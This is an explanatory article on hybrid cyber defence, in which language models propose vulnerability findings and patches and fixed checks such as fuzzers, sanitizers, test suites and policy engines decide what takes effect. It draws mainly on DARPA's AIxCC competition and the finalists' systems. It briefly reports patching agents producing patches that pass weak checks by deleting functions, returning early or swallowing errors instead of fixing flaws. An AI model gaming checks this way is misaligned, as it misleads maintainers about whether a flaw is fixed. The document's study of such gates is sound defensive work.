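# Hybrid cyber defence: language models that propose, and fixed checks that decide what runs

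## What hybrid cyber defence systems are made of

Hybrid cyber defence combines a general-purpose large language model (LLM) with conventional security software. The model suggests where a program has a flaw, how to rewrite the faulty lines, or how to respond to an intruder. Software with fixed rules then decides whether the suggestion takes effect. An LLM can read unfamiliar code and guess well at what is wrong with it, but some of its guesses are bad. Crash reports and failed tests are an easy way to expose many of the bad ones. There is disagreement about how many still get past the checks and how much the restrictions hinder the model.

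Engineers combine language models with fixed checks in software repair and network defence. In software repair, a cyber reasoning system (CRS) finds, confirms and patches vulnerabilities on its own. Network defence involves reading alerts and taking containment actions, which limit an intrusion by, for example, isolating a machine or disabling an account. In both fields, the model may answer one narrow question at a time, or it may run as an LLM agent, repeatedly choosing a tool, reading the output and deciding the next step.

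In the basic pattern, the model proposes, a fixed procedure checks, and only what passes takes effect. Much of the published evidence comes from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition between cyber reasoning systems that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In *SoK*, a systematic study of the competition, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found the same loop in the patching code of all seven finalists. The model writes a patch, in some systems after a separate diagnosis of the bug's cause. The system rebuilds the program with the patch and tests it. If the patch fails, the model gets the failure report and tries again. If it passes, the system submits it unless it is a duplicate.

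### The tools

Most of the checking tools are older than language models. One hypothetical flaw can show what each does. Suppose an image viewer uses the width written at the start of an image file without checking it, so a file with a false width makes the viewer write past the end of the memory set aside for the picture.

Static analysis examines code without running it. In the viewer, it could flag the line that copies image data without checking the length, though it might also flag a dozen harmless lines that look similar. A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs to make it fail, so it would feed the viewer thousands of damaged image files. A sanitizer is instrumentation that makes a program stop and report a given kind of error. It would halt the viewer at the first out-of-bounds write, even if the viewer would otherwise have displayed a picture. Symbolic execution treats the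 input as a set of unknowns and works out which values make the program follow a given path through its code. If the viewer reads the width only after a checksum matches, symbolic execution could solve for a matching checksum, which random guessing would almost never find.

All this work aims at a proof of vulnerability (PoV), an input that demonstrably triggers the flaw. Here, that is an image file that crashes the viewer. The PoV also helps test a patch, because a repaired viewer should open or refuse that file without crashing. A test suite runs the program on cases with known right answers to check whether the repair has broken anything else. The viewer's suite might open two hundred ordinary photographs and compare the results with stored copies. A formal verifier checks a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification for every possible input. It could establish that the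 viewer never writes outside its memory, whatever file it opens, but it would not catch wrong colours unless the specification covered them.

Security researchers use the term "oracle" for any procedure that decides whether a result is right. Oracles differ in strength. A crash is strong evidence that a flaw exists. The absence of a crash after a patch is much weaker evidence that the flaw is gone, because it covers only one input. A test suite covers the cases someone thought to include. A proof covers every input, but only if someone has written a correct specification.

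Network defence needs other kinds of check. A policy engine is software that uses written rules to allow, deny or escalate a requested action. It might let a model isolate an office laptop immediately but refer any request to isolate a payroll server to the person on duty. A constrained action space is a fixed list of the only actions an agent can take. An agent that can only watch, scan, isolate or restore from backup cannot rewrite the firewall, even if doing so would help.

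### Execution gates and process limits

Designers can restrict a model at two points. An execution gate is a fixed check that a proposal must pass before it takes effect, such as a rebuild followed by a test suite. A process limit restricts how the model develops a proposal, for example by requiring a set sequence of steps or allowing only a short list of tools. Policy engines and constrained action spaces count as execution gates because they restrict what can happen, not how the model arrives at a request.

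A system can have a gate and almost no process limit. Zhang and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on the flaws from the AIxCC final. They gave it the crash report and a working PoV and let it decide how to repair each flaw. Each patch then had to build, block the PoV when it was replayed, and pass the functional tests.

The competition also produced a case of the reverse. Organisers sent the finalists 13 static-analysis reports, five of them false, and asked for a verdict on each. Shellphish, a team from Arizona State University, built a component just for this task and submitted the model's verdicts untested. It got 9 of the 13 right. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, submitted a verdict only when a report matched a crash its system had already produced. It submitted one verdict, which was correct. Because it required a crash, which can confirm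 that a report is true but not that it is false, Trail of Bits gave no verdict on the other 12. The crash test could also be wrong, as when the winning system, Team Atlanta's, matched crashes to two of the false reports.

A process limit may make good proposals more likely or easier to produce, but it provides no evidence about any particular proposal. A gate tests every proposal, however it was produced, and the evidence it provides is only as good as its test. A designer with a strong test can therefore let the model choose its own route, but has more reason to restrict that route if the test is weak. Team Atlanta made the related point that running several unreliable patching agents side by side works only where some oracle can pick out the good answers.

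A gate can pass a bad proposal (a false acceptance) or reject a good one (a false rejection). Team Atlanta call a patch that survives replay of the PoV only "likely correct", because a patch can stop the crash without fixing the flaw, for instance by wrapping a Java program's entry point in a handler that catches and ignores every error. As an example of false rejection, Zhang and colleagues describe a flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, that appears only on the second run of the same input. The organisers replayed each input 100 times by default, but systems that replayed it only once discarded valid PoVs.

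The share of accepted work that is wrong depends on both the model's accuracy and the gate's rate of false acceptance. Suppose 20 percent of a model's patches are right, and the gate passes every right patch and one in ten of the wrong ones. Out of 100 patches, the gate passes 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so about 29 percent of the accepted patches are wrong. If a better model gets 60 percent right, the same gate passes 60 right patches and 4 wrong ones, and the wrong share drops to about 6 percent. The accuracy of a system's output therefore reflects the model and the gate together.

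### Where a proposal can be tried first

A code repair system can test a proposed patch on a copy of the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where failure does no harm. The main drawback is the time this takes. Team Atlanta said that validating a single patch to nginx, a widely used web server, took more than ten minutes, so they limited their system to six patching agents.

Defenders can seldom test an action on a live network before running it. An organisation may keep a test network, but it contains neither the intruder nor the staff who need the machine for work. Whether disabling an account stops the intruder, and what legitimate work it also stops, often becomes clear only once the account is off. A gate therefore has to work from the request, including which machine it affects, what evidence supports it and how easily the action can be undone.

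DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge ran from 2014 to 2016, before language models could contribute. According to DARPA's *CGC*, a summary of the programme, seven systems competed in the final on 4 August 2016, on a closed network in Las Vegas. Each had to find flaws in software it had never analysed, protect its own hosts and keep the software working. The setting was artificial. Team Atlanta note that programs on the contest platform could make only seven kinds of request to the operating system, known as system calls. The systems were rule-driven, and Computerworld described them as applying preset policies to the characteristics of the code they found.

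DARPA (2016) named Mayhem, from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, as the winner. *The Only Winning Move* (2016), an analysis of the contest's score data, reports that Mayhem did nothing for roughly the last 30 of the 96 rounds. It also calculates that a system that did nothing throughout would have scored 258,500 points against Mayhem's 270,042, enough for third place. That placing is an estimate. The analysis's author did not audit the official scores, and some attacks that would have hurt an idle system may have gone uncounted because they arrived only after every real competitor had patched. The scoring formula itself, however, penalised clumsy intervention. It multiplied a security score by an availability score, so a patch that slowed or broke a service lost points straight away, while untouched software kept its full availability.

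### The AIxCC final

AIxCC pursued the same goal with real open-source software and commercial language models, but without the live network. Systems sent their patches to the organisers, who tested them, so a bad patch didn't take down any service. The results therefore provide evidence about the sandbox setting but little about containment.

Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final. The scored round opened in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas. The systems ran for 142.7 hours without human help, and the organisers cut off each team's access to its own cloud account when the round opened. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credits. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025) sorted the designs by whether conventional tools led, the model led, or the two shared the work.

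The scored part had 48 challenges from 24 C and Java projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. In the 16 full scans, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the 32 delta scans, the system had to find flaws that a given set of code changes introduced or exposed. Most of the flaws were new ones that the organisers had modelled on historical bugs, so that a model could not recall them from its training data. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), the maintainer of curl, a data-transfer tool, describes one example, in which the organisers added support for an invented protocol and put what he calls a rather crude error in it.

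Every challenge came with one or more harnesses, which are small programs that feed an input to the software under test. A flaw counted only if an input sent through a harness crashed the software. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) set the points as follows.

| Submission | Points | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| PoV | 1 to 2 | The input reliably reproduces a crash |
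| Patch | 3 to 6 | The program builds and passes its functional tests, and the patch fixes at least one known flaw |
| Verdict on a static-analysis report | 0.5 to 1 | The verdict is right |
| Bundle linking a PoV, patch or report for one flaw | −7 to 7 | Every link is right; any wrong link makes the score negative |

To count as fixing a flaw, a patch had to stop every PoV for that flaw from every team and from the organisers, which was a stricter test than a team could run with its own replay. The rules also barred repairs that hide a problem instead of fixing it, such as suppressing a memory error by deleting every instruction that frees memory, and provided for further review after the round.

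For PoVs, patches and verdicts, the lower figure in each range reflects time decay. A submission earned its full value multiplied by 0.5 + (time remaining ÷ twice the total time), so an immediate answer kept everything and a last-minute one kept half. An accuracy multiplier then scaled the total for each challenge:

multiplier = 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴

Here *r* is the accurate share of a system's counted submissions on that challenge. A system loses almost none of its score at 90 percent accuracy, about 6 percent at 50 percent accuracy, and about 13 percent at 40 percent accuracy.

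If a system submits a PoV, a matching patch and a bundle linking them, all exactly halfway through the time allowed, the time factor is 0.75. The PoV then earns 1.5 points and the patch 4.5. A bundle of a PoV and a patch earns half their combined value, here 3 points, so the total is 9. If the system also sends three patches that fix nothing, three of its six submissions are accurate, the multiplier is 0.9375, and the score falls to 8.44. A fourth such patch lowers it to 8.04.

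The penalty starts very low. In this example, the first useless patch loses less than 0.04 points, while a correct patch for another flaw would earn at least 3, so a speculative patch was worth sending even with a small chance of being right. The penalty for each further error grows as errors accumulate, and it changed the standings. Theori, a company from Austin, lost 16.3 points to the multiplier and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. DARPA chose this penalty for false acceptance for a contest, and the consequences may be very different for a maintainer who ships a bad patch. Patches that built but failed the functional tests carried no accuracy penalty, because developers routinely revise their work after a failed test and the organisers wanted to allow the same.

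### Results and conflicting counts

Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, ahead of Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. The margin is a poor measure of which team used language models best. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to stability, because the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on and then largely stopped scoring, probably after one very large project filled their disks.

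In the award ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, programme manager Carney listed 70 planted flaws, of which the seven teams' systems together found 54 and patched 43. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later corrected the 70 to 63, and Zhang and colleagues also count 63 scored flaws. The numbers found and patched did not change, so the percentages found and patched rose.

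| Source | Planted flaws | Found | Patched | Unknown flaws found | Unknown flaws patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carney | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 18 | 11 |
| DARPA, corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 18 | 11 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 63 | – | – | 25 | 12 |

The systems patched 68 percent of all 63 flaws, or 80 percent of the 54 they found, though DARPA's corrected announcement still describes the 68 percent in one place as a share of the flaws identified. Either figure is a large improvement on the semifinal of August 2024, where the systems found 37 percent of the planted flaws and patched 25 percent.

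The previously unknown flaws are harder to count, because nobody had listed them beforehand. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, six in C projects and twelve in Java. Zhang and colleagues, working from the competition database, count 25 across ten projects, 12 of them patched. Woeste reported in *Hack to the Future* in May 2026 that the engineers who handled disclosure to the affected projects had reproduced 27 issues, and she lists six projects. The count may have grown as people sorted through the crashes, which would explain some of the difference, but the lists of projects suggest that the sources also used different criteria for what to include.

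Some of the 27 were not security problems. The Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for reading office documents, tells users to expect any type of exception when they process a file, so it does not count an exception alone as a vulnerability. A gate that tests for failure will always pass such a finding, because the input does make the program fail.

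## Designs in which conventional tools lead and the model assists

The case for putting conventional tools in charge rests on their evidence, since anyone can replay a crashing input and see the crash. A model's description of a possible flaw is less useful to a maintainer, who still has to find out whether it is true. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) notes that curl closed its bug bounty programme after AI-written reports of unconfirmed flaws overwhelmed the reviewers. Fuzzers also run for days without a charge for each query. Zhang and colleagues report that Trail of Bits used models only where conventional tools fell short. Team Atlanta similarly concluded from the competition that AI alone is not enough.

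Ordinary fuzzers can find many flaws without a language model. Zhang and colleagues ran them alone on the planted flaws from the AIxCC final, giving each harness 16 processor cores and up to six hours. Over three runs, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. The test somewhat favoured the fuzzers, because the researchers used only harnesses that they knew led to a flaw.

The fuzzers found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Java inputs often have to follow strict formats such as XML, and many of the Java flaws made the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. Six of the seven finalists found between 7 and 16 flaws that plain fuzzing had missed. Zhang and colleagues credit the models for most of these finds, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in any other way. Most of the extra flaws were found in delta scans, where the code change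 helps narrow the search. To reach others, an input had to get through a compression step or match a text pattern, which random changes almost never achieve.

A model can help in these gaps by writing seeds, the starting inputs that a fuzzer then alters. Six finalists used a model this way, and all six had it write Python scripts that generate the seeds. A script can compute a checksum or compress a block of data exactly, which a model writing raw bytes would often get wrong.

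### Buttercup

Trail of Bits called its system Buttercup. The company's engineers decided in advance how to divide up the work of finding and fixing a flaw, and gave the model only some of the pieces. With the image viewer from the previous section as the example, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Buttercup builds the viewer with sanitizers and starts a fuzzer (libFuzzer for C, Jazzer for Java).
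2. A model reads the harness to see what kind of file it expects and writes a script that generates such files. If the fuzzer keeps getting stuck at one point in the code, the model writes seeds meant to get past it. A separate agent tries to write a crashing file outright, and its failed attempts become seeds too.
3. The fuzzer alters the files until one crashes the viewer. Buttercup reproduces the crash, compares it with earlier ones and submits the file as a PoV if it is new.
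4. Four agents work on the repair in a fixed order. One looks for the root cause, here the unchecked width. The next picks a strategy, such as refusing files whose width doesn't match their data, and another writes the code. A reflection agent reads the report of any failure and advises on the next attempt.
5. Buttercup rebuilds the viewer, replays several PoVs and runs the functional tests. It then works out the smallest set of patches that covers every PoV it knows of, and submits those.

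Replaying several PoVs matters because a program can reach the same flaw by more than one route. Suppose the viewer uses the same copying code for full-size pictures and thumbnails. A patch that checks the width only when the viewer opens a full-size picture would stop one crashing file but not another that reaches the copying code when the viewer makes a thumbnail.

The fixed order of the four agents is a process limit, and it lets Buttercup use cheaper models. Trail of Bits avoided high-end reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and cost more to run. According to Zhang and colleagues, the team believed that mid-tier models suffice once someone has broken the problem down well. Trail of Bits says on its page about the system, *Buttercup*, that it used only non-reasoning models. Buttercup made more than 100,000 model requests in the final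 for $21,100, or at most about 21 cents each.

Team Atlanta similarly reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, often beat larger models and reasoning models on their tasks. They guess that it was less prone to overthink simple fixes. But the evidence for mid-tier models is thin. It comes from models used in 2025, and Buttercup's placing reflects the whole system, so it can't show how a stronger model would have done in the same pipeline.

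Despite the narrow tasks, Buttercup's repairs went beyond trivial fixes. Trail of Bits (2025) reports that Buttercup found 28 vulnerabilities and patched 19. Its successful patches included a one-line change, and it also submitted the longest patch in the competition, at more than 300 lines.

### Atlantis

Team Atlanta built several systems and ran them together as Atlantis, whereas Trail of Bits built a single divided pipeline. The approach borrows from N-version programming, in which separate groups write versions of the same program so that one mistake is unlikely to affect them all. Atlantis has three bug-finding modules that exchange inputs but share little else, so one can fail without stopping the others.

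Atlantis-C recompiles the target with heavy instrumentation and uses a model sparingly, to write seeds and alter inputs. Atlantis-Multilang takes the more cautious approach of adding no instrumentation to the build, and relies much more on the model. Atlantis-Java looks for flaw patterns particular to Java. Kim, Han and colleagues (2025), in *ATLANTIS*, planned for about 1,500 processor cores on each full scan and 3,000 on each delta scan. They set aside about three-quarters of the model budget for finding flaws and most of the rest for patching.

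Team Atlanta sort their uses of the model by how far they trust it. In the most cautious use, the model extends a conventional tool, for instance by supplying a fuzzer with seeds. With more trust, it guesses the format a harness expects, and the fuzzer treats the guess as a hint. A wrong hint wastes time but can't create a false finding. In the most trusting use, an agent explores the code on its own and writes inputs meant to trigger a flaw, though these still count only if the program fails. The model is hardly assisting in that case, so the team's system, Atlantis, is a mixture of designs.

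The team also put much effort into older forms of program analysis, because even leading research tools could not handle large real programs. The benefit of that work is less clear. Atlantis included concolic execution, a form of symbolic execution that starts from an actual run of the program. Chin and colleagues attribute 1.7 percent of the system's results to it. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug, another finalist, both used classic directed fuzzing, which steers a fuzzer towards chosen lines of code. According to Zhang and colleagues, directed fuzzing found no flaw in the delta scans that systems without it had missed. The competition provides good evidence for keeping fuzzers and sanitizers in the leading role, but weaker evidence for the more elaborate analysis.

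Team Atlanta first tried to build a single patching agent for every kind of flaw, but it became complicated and brittle. In the final, the team ran eight agents with deliberately different designs, six of its own and two open-source (Team Atlanta, *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching*). *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Vincent, which infers the rules the surrounding code follows before it writes a patch. Martian uses separate agents to locate the fault and edit the code, while Prism repeats analysis, patching and evaluation until a patch passes.

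When a PoV arrives, a main node passes it to four worker nodes. Each worker runs its agents one after another and stops at the first patch that works. The main node then retests that patch with the organisers' own unmodified scripts, because the agents use shortcuts such as cached builds to save time.

Accepting the first patch that passes the checks favours fast agents, but Kim and colleagues noticed that some of these agents produced patches that removed a function or made it return early. Such patches can pass when a project has few tests. To make up for this weak check, the team put the agents with better records first.

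### Why varied output needs an oracle

A model may answer the same question differently each time, which is why Team Atlanta insist on an oracle. They prefer to call this variation creativity, though machine learning researchers call some of it hallucination. In other tasks a system might take a vote among several models, but two correct patches can share almost no lines, so matching patches can't be counted as votes. The usual checks can at least reject many of the bad patches, which Team Atlanta call partial verifiability.

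Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of using several agents. Suppose that, for any flaw, an agent writes a correct patch 40 percent of the time, a wrong patch that passes the checks 10 percent of the time, and a patch that fails them 50 percent of the time. Given 100 flaws, one agent produces 50 accepted patches, of which 10 are wrong. If four such agents try each flaw in turn until a patch passes, and their results are independent, the system accepts about 94 patches, of which about 19 are wrong.

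The extra agents nearly double the number of correct repairs, from 40 to 75, but a fifth of the accepted patches are wrong with or without them. More variety produces passing patches for more flaws, but it doesn't make the checks any better at separating good patches from bad.

### PatchIsland

PatchIsland is the patching component of Atlantis. Kim and colleagues present it as a system that could be added to any continuous fuzzing service. Such services find far more crashes than there are underlying flaws. In the AIxCC final, 99 of the team's PoVs came from 33 planted flaws. Fuzzers usually group crashes by comparing stack traces, the lists of functions that were running when the program crashed, but one flaw can produce different traces.

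PatchIsland uses its own patches to sort the crashes, in two phases:

- **Crashes.** When a crash arrives, the system replays it against every patch it already has. If one of them stops the crash, the system treats the crash as a duplicate and does no more work on it. Each new patch also triggers a check of the crashes still in the queue.
- **Patches.** When a new patch arrives, the system replays the PoVs that belong to each older patch. If the new patch stops all the PoVs of an older one, the system merges the two and submits the new patch as an update.

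The method assumes that the patches are right. A patch that merely hides crashes could lead the system to discard a different flaw as a duplicate. This did not happen in the final, as far as Kim and colleagues could tell from incomplete logs. Wrong patches absorbed only three PoVs, and a manual check showed that the system had grouped all three correctly. Kim and colleagues also worry about a "superman patch", a complicated patch that fixes several issues at once and keeps absorbing others.

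In an internal test on 92 planted flaws that the organisers released after the competition, PatchIsland repaired 84, Buttercup's patcher repaired 57, and the patcher from Theori's system, RoboDuck, repaired 16. (One sentence of the paper swaps the last two figures, but its project-by-project counts match the figures given here.) A patch counted as a repair if it stopped the PoV and passed the functional tests, whether or not it was correct. The comparison may be unfair to Buttercup and RoboDuck, because Kim and colleagues had to separate the two patchers from the rest of those systems.

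In the same experiments, repeating one good agent achieved nearly as much as combining five different ones. Kim and colleagues ran five of their agents separately, five times each, and counted a flaw as repaired if any of the five runs succeeded. The two best agents repaired 84 flaws each, and all five together repaired 87. In PatchIsland itself, the first agent in line accounted for 91 percent of the successes.

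The stronger argument for using several agents is that the system keeps working when one fails. During the final, Martian stopped working once because a supporting program failed to start, and other agents wrote the patches instead. PatchIsland patched 31 of the 43 flaws that Atlantis found, and no other team patched as many. It also patched a previously unknown flaw in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files. That patch matched the maintainers' own fix except for one blank line. Someone proposed the maintainers' fix after PatchIsland had generated its patch, and Kim and colleagues could not establish whether the fix came from PatchIsland's.

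### BugBuster, Lacrosse and Artiphishell

The other three systems of this kind gave the model different amounts of work. BugBuster, from 42-b3yond-6ug, relied on fuzzing and program analysis to find flaws and used the model for little more than writing seeds. It ran its single patching agent with 16 combinations of prompt content and temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Lacrosse used models to list suspected flaws but not to write PoVs, and moved from cheaper models to more expensive ones when a patch failed. Artiphishell, Shellphish's system of 53 components, gave models the most work. They wrote seeds, PoVs and descriptions of input formats, and annotated the code so that a fuzzer could detect when it was making progress. Artiphishell also had some of the strictest checks on patches, including five minutes of fuzzing on the repaired program.

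Trail of Bits published how much each finalist spent during the final. The table lists those figures alongside Zhang and colleagues' description of the model's role in finding flaws.

| System | What the model wrote when looking for flaws | Spent on models | Spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Seeds, input formats, PoVs | $29,400 | $73,900 |
| Buttercup | Seeds, PoVs | $21,100 | $18,500 |
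| Artiphishell | Seeds, input formats, PoVs | $2,900 | $54,900 |
| BugBuster | Seeds | $1,100 | $38,700 |
| Lacrosse | Seeds, lists of suspected flaws | $631 | $7,100 |

Two of the low figures may be misleading because Lacrosse stopped working early in the round and Shellphish reported that it had set its model budget incorrectly.

Even so, the finalists' spending doesn't fit well with the claim that conventional tools are the cheap part. Six of the seven, all but Trail of Bits, spent more on computing than on models. Fuzzing costs little per input, but fuzzers try a great many inputs, and the computing totals also include builds and patch tests. Buttercup cost $181 per competition point and Atlantis $263, but Theori's RoboDuck, in which the model leads, cost less than either at $151.

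### No patch without a PoV

Trail of Bits, Team Atlanta, Shellphish and 42-b3yond-6ug all required a PoV before their systems would write a patch. Lacrosse did not, and neither did Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, two teams that gave the model a larger role.

Without a PoV, the gate is much weaker. A program with an undiscovered flaw already builds and passes its functional tests, so a patch that does nothing would pass too. Lacrosse therefore held back patches without a PoV until 30 minutes before the deadline.

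Atlantis could write patches without a PoV. Team Atlanta argued about whether to allow this, tried it on their own benchmark and decided against it, citing the accuracy multiplier in the scoring. By their calculation, their accuracy of 91 percent gave a multiplier of 0.9999, while Theori's 44 percent gave 0.9044. They also admit that Theori got three correct patches without a PoV, and say they would like to explore the method further.

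The comparison with Theori is a weak argument for the rule. Zhang and colleagues trace most of Theori's wrong patches to bursts of submissions on one or two challenges, probably because the system generated patches in parallel and didn't remove enough duplicates. The scoring formula also penalised an occasional bad guess only lightly. The accuracy of bundles may be a better argument. A patch written in response to a PoV comes with the right PoV attached, and 79 of the 85 bundles that linked only a PoV and a patch were correct, compared with one of the three that linked a patch to a static-analysis report without a PoV.

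In shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, two of the systems that required a PoV also repaired flaws they had never triggered. The same mistake appears five times in one long function, and some patches fixed every instance together. The PoV requirement still excluded any flaw that a system could neither trigger nor fix by chance in this way.

### After the competition

All seven teams published their code. Trail of Bits released a version of its system that runs on an ordinary laptop, with a model budget to suit a single project (*Buttercup is now open-source!*, 2025).

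More than six months later, Chin and colleagues examined all seven codebases and judged the systems largely unusable outside the teams that built them. Each team had written its own version of the same supporting software, such as spending controls for the models. The code depended on a competition cloud that no longer existed, and Atlantis alone needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Outsiders could not take one part from any of the systems, such as Buttercup's patcher, and combine it with another team's fuzzer.

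The verdict is a bit too sweeping for some of the seven systems. Chin and colleagues' own comparison lists standalone versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain, and a guide to running Artiphishell locally. The verdict fits Atlantis, BugBuster and Lacrosse best. The complaint about extracting individual parts applies to all seven.

OSS-CRS is a framework that runs cyber reasoning systems on a single machine. It accepts any project in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free fuzzing service, which covers more than 1,000 open-source projects. Each system runs in its own container with a fixed share of processor cores and memory and a spending limit for models. Systems exchange seeds, PoVs and patches through a shared folder and never communicate directly. A fuzzer from one team could therefore supply crashes to a patcher from another.

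Chin and colleagues moved Atlantis's three bug-finding modules to the framework, and each took between one and a little over four person-days. They then ran Atlantis on eight projects, giving each up to 24 hours, 16 cores and $50 of model credit. Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. By the time of publication, maintainers had fixed three of the 10, confirmed a fourth and not yet responded about the other six. The team checked every patch by hand before sending it.

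This is good evidence that the system works on a small budget outside the competition. It is weaker evidence for the hybrid design, because no one ran plain fuzzers on the same projects to see how many of the 10 bugs took a model to find. Some of the projects had been fuzzed for years, but others had only just joined OSS-Fuzz, and their bugs may have been easier to find.

In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, took on OSS-CRS as a project. Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, reports that Team Atlanta had by then used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, including the programming language PHP and the widely used caching system memcached. OpenSSF also committed to providing reviewers to check reports and patches after the automatic checks and before they reach maintainers. OSS-CRS can now collect patches from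 several systems and select the one most likely to be correct, whereas Atlantis took the first that passed.

Development has continued. OpenSSF's *Apply Now* (2026), published on 4 December, is a call for two trainees to build new systems on the framework, each of which has to beat a baseline agent. Combining parts from rival teams, one of the framework's original purposes, has progressed more slowly. OpenSSF's *CRS Registry* lists three of Atlantis's patching agents as registered, but the patchers from Buttercup and 42-b3yond-6ug only as planned. Four of the other registered systems are built on general-purpose coding agents: Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Gemini.

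## Designs in which the model leads and tools check its work

Other designers let the model direct the search and use conventional tools to confirm what it finds. They point out that a human security researcher reads the code, suspects a particular line, and works out what input would reach that line and make it fail. A fuzzer that alters bytes at random does none of this, but a model can work out the input format from the source code, follow the conditions that guard a suspect line, and notice code that doesn't belong. If the model is wrong, the program doesn't crash, and only the attempt is wasted.

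In an AIxCC practice round, the organisers hid a backdoor in FreeRDP, a remote desktop program, and scrambled the code to make it hard to understand. Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025) describes how a model flagged the code as a backdoor just from reading it. Theori's system, RoboDuck, then triggered the backdoor without help from a fuzzer.

Theori's team included people who had worked on Mayhem, the winner of the 2016 contest, so they knew the conventional tools well. They still chose an "LLM-first" approach (Theori, 2025), partly because it was the most exciting way to build the system. They also expected the system to improve without extra work whenever the models did. Zhang and colleagues found agents that write crashing inputs directly in five of the seven finalists, so Theori is wrong to say that no other team used models this way. Theori's system, RoboDuck, differed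 more in emphasis. It could go from source code to a PoV without a fuzzer, and its fuzzers served as a backup.

### RoboDuck

RoboDuck begins by collecting thousands of suspected flaws. Infer, a static analyser from Meta, reports operations that it cannot prove safe. In the image viewer from the earlier example, these would include the unchecked copy and many harmless lines. About 99.9 percent of Infer's reports were false alarms in Theori's setup, and the final version of RoboDuck used it only on C programs. Models add more candidates by reading either one function at a time or several related files together. They found several flaws that conventional tools had missed, but they also raise many false alarms. In delta scans, an agent reads the code change and looks for flaws it introduced.

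The next step ranks the candidates. RoboDuck asks a language model whether each report is "likely" or "unlikely" to be real. Before the model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every word it might produce next, and RoboDuck uses the probabilities of these two words to rank the reports. The model might answer "likely" for two reports, with a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.55 for the other, so the first would rank higher. The probabilities vary a little from run to run, so RoboDuck takes several samples. This costs about a tenth of a cent per report.

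An agent then studies the top 20 percent, or fewer if the budget runs out. It browses the source code, decides whether each report is valid, and adds detail to those it judges valid. This costs about 50 cents per report. For 10,000 reports, scoring costs $10 and studying the top 2,000 costs $1,000, while studying all of them would cost $5,000. However, the agent misses any real flaw that the scoring put in the bottom 80 percent.

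Even a good filter leaves mostly false alarms. If 99.9 percent of those 10,000 reports are false, only 10 are real. Suppose all 10 rank in the top fifth, and the agent accepts them and dismisses 95 percent of the other 1,990 reports there. About 100 false reports still get through, and distinguishing them from the real ones requires a crash.

For each surviving report, RoboDuck therefore tries to produce a PoV. One agent writes an "input encoder", a Python function that turns meaningful values into the bytes a harness reads. For the viewer, the function might take a width, a height and some pixels and return an image file. The agent can check in a debugger that a test value ends up in the right variable, and RoboDuck reuses the finished encoder for every later attempt on that harness. Another agent looks for values that trigger the flaw. It can query one helper about the source code and another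 about why its last attempt never reached the suspect line. Three such agents, each using a different model, work on each flaw at once, and RoboDuck stops the other two when one succeeds. RoboDuck also passes the agents' inputs to its fuzzers as seeds, and sometimes a fuzzer crashed the program before an agent could.

Ordinary code runs each input and checks for a crash, so the agent does not judge its own success. When RoboDuck triggered the FreeRDP backdoor, the program printed more text than the system would pass back, and the agent received only an error message suggesting another approach. The surrounding code had already detected the crash, saved the input and stopped the agent.

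RoboDuck also found a flaw in FreeRDP that the organisers had not planted. It was an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation doesn't fit in the space reserved for it. Theori's fuzzers had never found it, despite many hours on many processor cores, and the team had only seen that part of the program run when a model wrote the input. The agent triggered the flaw in about 40 minutes, at a cost of about $4.25. The case is a good example of what model-led search can do, but Theori picked it as an illustration, and says that RoboDuck had spotted the same flaw in several runs but rarely managed to trigger it.

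To save time, RoboDuck starts writing a patch while the agents are still working on the PoV. Once a PoV exists, the system replays it on the patched program. If the program still crashes, the patching agent starts again, this time with the PoV as a test. Theori describes two unplanted flaws in SQLite, a widely used database engine. RoboDuck had to redo the early patch for one because it proved incomplete, but the early patch for the other was sufficient.

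### Submitting patches without a PoV

RoboDuck could also submit speculative patches, which had no PoV behind them, but a rule limited how often it did so. Trail of Bits, working from an interview before the code was public, understood that Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a PoV. Zhang and colleagues later read the code and found that RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes, then submitted speculative patches only if its PoV-backed patches had been succeeding. If a PoV turned up later, RoboDuck linked it to the earlier patch.

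The rule limits the number of unconfirmed patches submitted but doesn't test them. This makes sense under the AIxCC scoring formula. If a system submits a PoV, a correct patch and a correct bundle, then adds two patches that fix nothing, three of its five submissions are accurate and the multiplier is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.974. On the 9 points from the earlier scoring example, the two bad guesses lose 0.23 points, while one good guess would have earned at least 3. Guessing raises the expected score even if only one guess in ten is right. But a maintainer may spend an hour on each useless patch, so one correct patch in ten might not be worth the time.

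### Process limits in a model-led system

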